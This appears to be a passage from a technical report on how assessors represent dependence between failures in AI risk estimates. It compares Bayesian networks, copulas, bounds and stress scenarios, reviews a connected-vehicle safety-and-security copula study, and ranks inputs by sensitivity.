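An assessor can represent dependence in five main ways, and each needs different inputs. In a Bayesian network for the first example, an arrow runs from weak testing to each of the two failures.

| Representation | What the assessor must supply | What it leaves out | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common parent in a Bayesian network | A named cause, its probability, and the probability of each failure with and without it | Causes that nobody thought of | Someone knows the cause and could act on it |
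| Copula | Marginal distributions, a copula family and its parameters | The reason the failures coincide | Losses vary by degree, and records show how they vary together |
| Common shock | The probability of the shock and how many components it hits | Moderate clusters of failures | Many copies share an update, a supplier or a flaw |
| Bounds | Marginal distributions only | Which part of the range is plausible | Nobody can defend a dependence assumption, or every value in the range leads to the same decision |
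| Stress scenario | A detailed sequence of events and the resulting loss | How likely the events are | The organisation is planning reserves or recovery |

Bounds are the most defensible choice when nothing is known about dependence, but they can be too wide to be useful. Identifying a common cause can narrow them. In the first example, if an assessor accepts weak testing as a common cause and assumes that any remaining dependence is positive, the joint probability lies between 5.2 and 12 per cent. Assuming only that the overall dependence is positive gives a range of 2.4 to 12 per cent.

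Stress scenarios are useful when any probability estimate would be a guess. Gomes suggests three for companies that sell AI services. In the first, a decline in model quality makes every customer use more computation per task. In the second, an exploit spreads through the tools that models call. In the third, a single model fault triggers claims under every contract in which the provider accepts liability.

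A scenario can also show the value of a precaution when a summary probability does not. Suppose that the provider of the 1,000 deployments installs each update on 100 of them first, and that any fault shows up before the update goes further. The probability of 50 or more failures stays at about 0.05 per cent, because a bad update still affects 100 deployments, but the loss from a bad update falls by nine tenths.

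### Modelling causes or fitting a parameter

For two yes-or-no failures, a network and a copula can give the same joint probability. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.41 reproduces the 5.2 per cent from the first example. The two models give different results once somebody changes the system.

If better methods eliminate weak testing, the evaluation misses the danger 10 per cent of the time, the safeguard fails 5 per cent of the time, and the network gives a joint probability of 0.5 per cent. An analyst who put the new marginals into the copula but left the correlation at 0.41 would get 1.6 per cent, more than three times the network's figure. This is too high because the correlation was a by-product of weak testing and should have disappeared with it. A developer using the copula to decide whether to pay for better testing would therefore see much less benefit than one using the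 network.

This is the main argument for modelling causes. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI risk estimates should build on the logical links between the steps of a scenario. The counterargument is that analysts often do not know the causes. According to *Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models* (2006), modelling the sources of dependence mechanistically "will often be untenable", so analysts will often have to describe the dependence without explaining it.

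The same paper warns against the common shortcut of varying a correlation between its extremes and treating the results as the full range. The shortcut works for two yes-or-no failures, because a Gaussian copula covers the whole range from 0 to 12 per cent as its correlation goes from −1 to 1. It does not work for the 1,000 deployments, because in a one-factor Gaussian model the probability of 50 or more failures never exceeds about 0.45 per cent for correlations between 0 and 1, although the marginals allow 2 per cent.

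Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, consider a driver-assistance system for connected vehicles in which a cyber attack may cause a hardware fault and a fault may weaken the defences against attack. They model the time until each kind of failure separately and join the two with a copula. No data set records attacks and faults occurring together in the same component, so they cannot fit the dependence parameter and instead compare results under assumed values.

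For a component early in its life, the probability of a security failure within 200 hours is 44 per cent and that of a hardware failure is 5.9 per cent. The probability of both is 2.6 per cent if the failures are independent and 5.4 per cent under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.65. The second figure is close to the maximum of 5.9 per cent (the Fréchet upper bound), since the joint probability cannot exceed that of a hardware failure alone. Because security failures are so common in the model, no form of dependence could raise the joint probability to more than 2.3 times its value under independence.

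The study reports 13.3 per cent for a t copula with the same correlation, but this figure is not comparable with the previous one, so the large difference between them cannot be attributed to tail dependence alone. Li and colleagues started the t copula calculation with a hardware failure probability of 10 per cent because the copula gave unstable numbers when both failure probabilities were close to zero.

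The study's most useful result is that releasing a security patch after 48 hours instead of 24 roughly doubles the probability of joint failure within 200 hours. This comes from its explicit model of the attack, in which attempts accelerate until the patch and then decline. The study also proves that the joint probability rises with the dependence parameter, but this is a property of the copulas and would hold for any two machines.

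Li and colleagues acknowledge that a copula does not measure how much one failure influences the other. They add a second model to measure this, with strength factors that they set by hand, and report that it behaves poorly when the dependence is strong or the patch comes late.

The study's marginal probabilities also need scrutiny. It takes attack data from a hacking contest in which 48 teams made 161,559 attacks in the first 56 hours and none succeeded. The study assumes an initial success probability of 3 in 100,000 per attack, which would predict about five successes in that many attacks. If the contest attacks are comparable to those in the model, the assumed rate is probably too high, and no choice of copula would correct it.

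The vehicle study suggests that an assessor should model the causes that somebody could change and use a parameter only for the dependence that remains. In the first AI example, the parameter could set how far the joint probability moves from the 5.2 per cent due to weak testing alone towards the maximum of 12 per cent. Setting it at a quarter gives 6.9 per cent. That quarter is a guess, but the assessor can state it and vary it, and the effect of better testing remains visible because the model includes testing separately.

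### Reporting a range and what drives it

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, note that even analysts who understand the importance of dependence sometimes ignore it for lack of data. They recommend using bounds or extreme forms of dependence instead of automatically assuming independence. An assessor following this advice could report that the joint probability for the dangerous model is 2.4 per cent under independence, is 5.2 per cent if weak testing is the only link, and cannot exceed 12 per cent for a single attempt at misuse.

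Whether that range is too wide depends on the decision. Touzet and colleagues describe a possible system in which regulators compare developers' risk estimates with thresholds set in advance. If the threshold for this joint failure were 1 per cent, the estimate would exceed it even under independence, and if it were 15 per cent, the estimate would stay below it under any dependence. Assuming positive dependence, more work on dependence could affect the decision only if the threshold lay between 2.4 and 12 per cent. A persistent attacker would raise the upper end of that range.

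The table shows which assumption most affects the probability that a released model is dangerous and has a failing safeguard. This probability was 0.57 per cent in the original calculation. Each row changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that a candidate is dangerous | 1% to 50% | 0.05% to 4.3% |
| Probability of weak testing | 5% to 50% | 0.18% to 1.3% |
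| Dependence, with the marginals fixed | Independence to the Fréchet upper bound | 0.26% to 1.3% |
| Safeguard failure after weak testing | 20% to 80% | 0.30% to 1.1% |
| Attempts on models that had weak testing | 1 to 10 | 0.57% to 1.3% |
| Safeguard failure after good testing | 2% to 10% | 0.54% to 0.61% |

The prior has the largest effect, with an 83-fold difference between its lowest and highest results. Dependence makes only a fivefold difference, so the choice of copula is secondary here, and the safeguard's performance after good testing needs little attention. This ranking depends on the range of values tried for each input, so a report should justify those ranges as carefully as its central estimates.

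Changing one input at a time can also miss dependence between the inputs. Do and Razavi (2020), in *Correlation effects*, call such effects "a major but often neglected component" of sensitivity analysis in their field, environmental modelling. For example, more capable models may be both more likely to be dangerous and harder to test well. If the prior and the probability of weak testing are both 50 per cent, the result is 9.1 per cent, more than twice the highest figure in the table.

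*Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) addresses analyses whose inputs are ranges instead of single numbers. In such an analysis, an assessor can fix one input at a time and see how much the range of results narrows. Sometimes this shows that dependence does not matter. For example, if the assessor knows only that one loss lies between zero and $10 million, its dependence on a second loss does not affect the bounds on their total. Ferson and colleagues list this among the surprising results for risk analysts, and knowing it can save a round of questions to experts.

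The input with the largest effect on the risk estimate may have little effect on the choice between precautions. At a prior of 10 per cent, halving the probability of weak testing cuts the risk from a released model by 45 per cent, and halving the safeguard's failure rates cuts it by 50 per cent. At a prior of 50 per cent, the reductions are 43 and 50 per cent. A developer choosing between these two precautions could therefore compare their costs without settling the prior, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the release would need to settle it.
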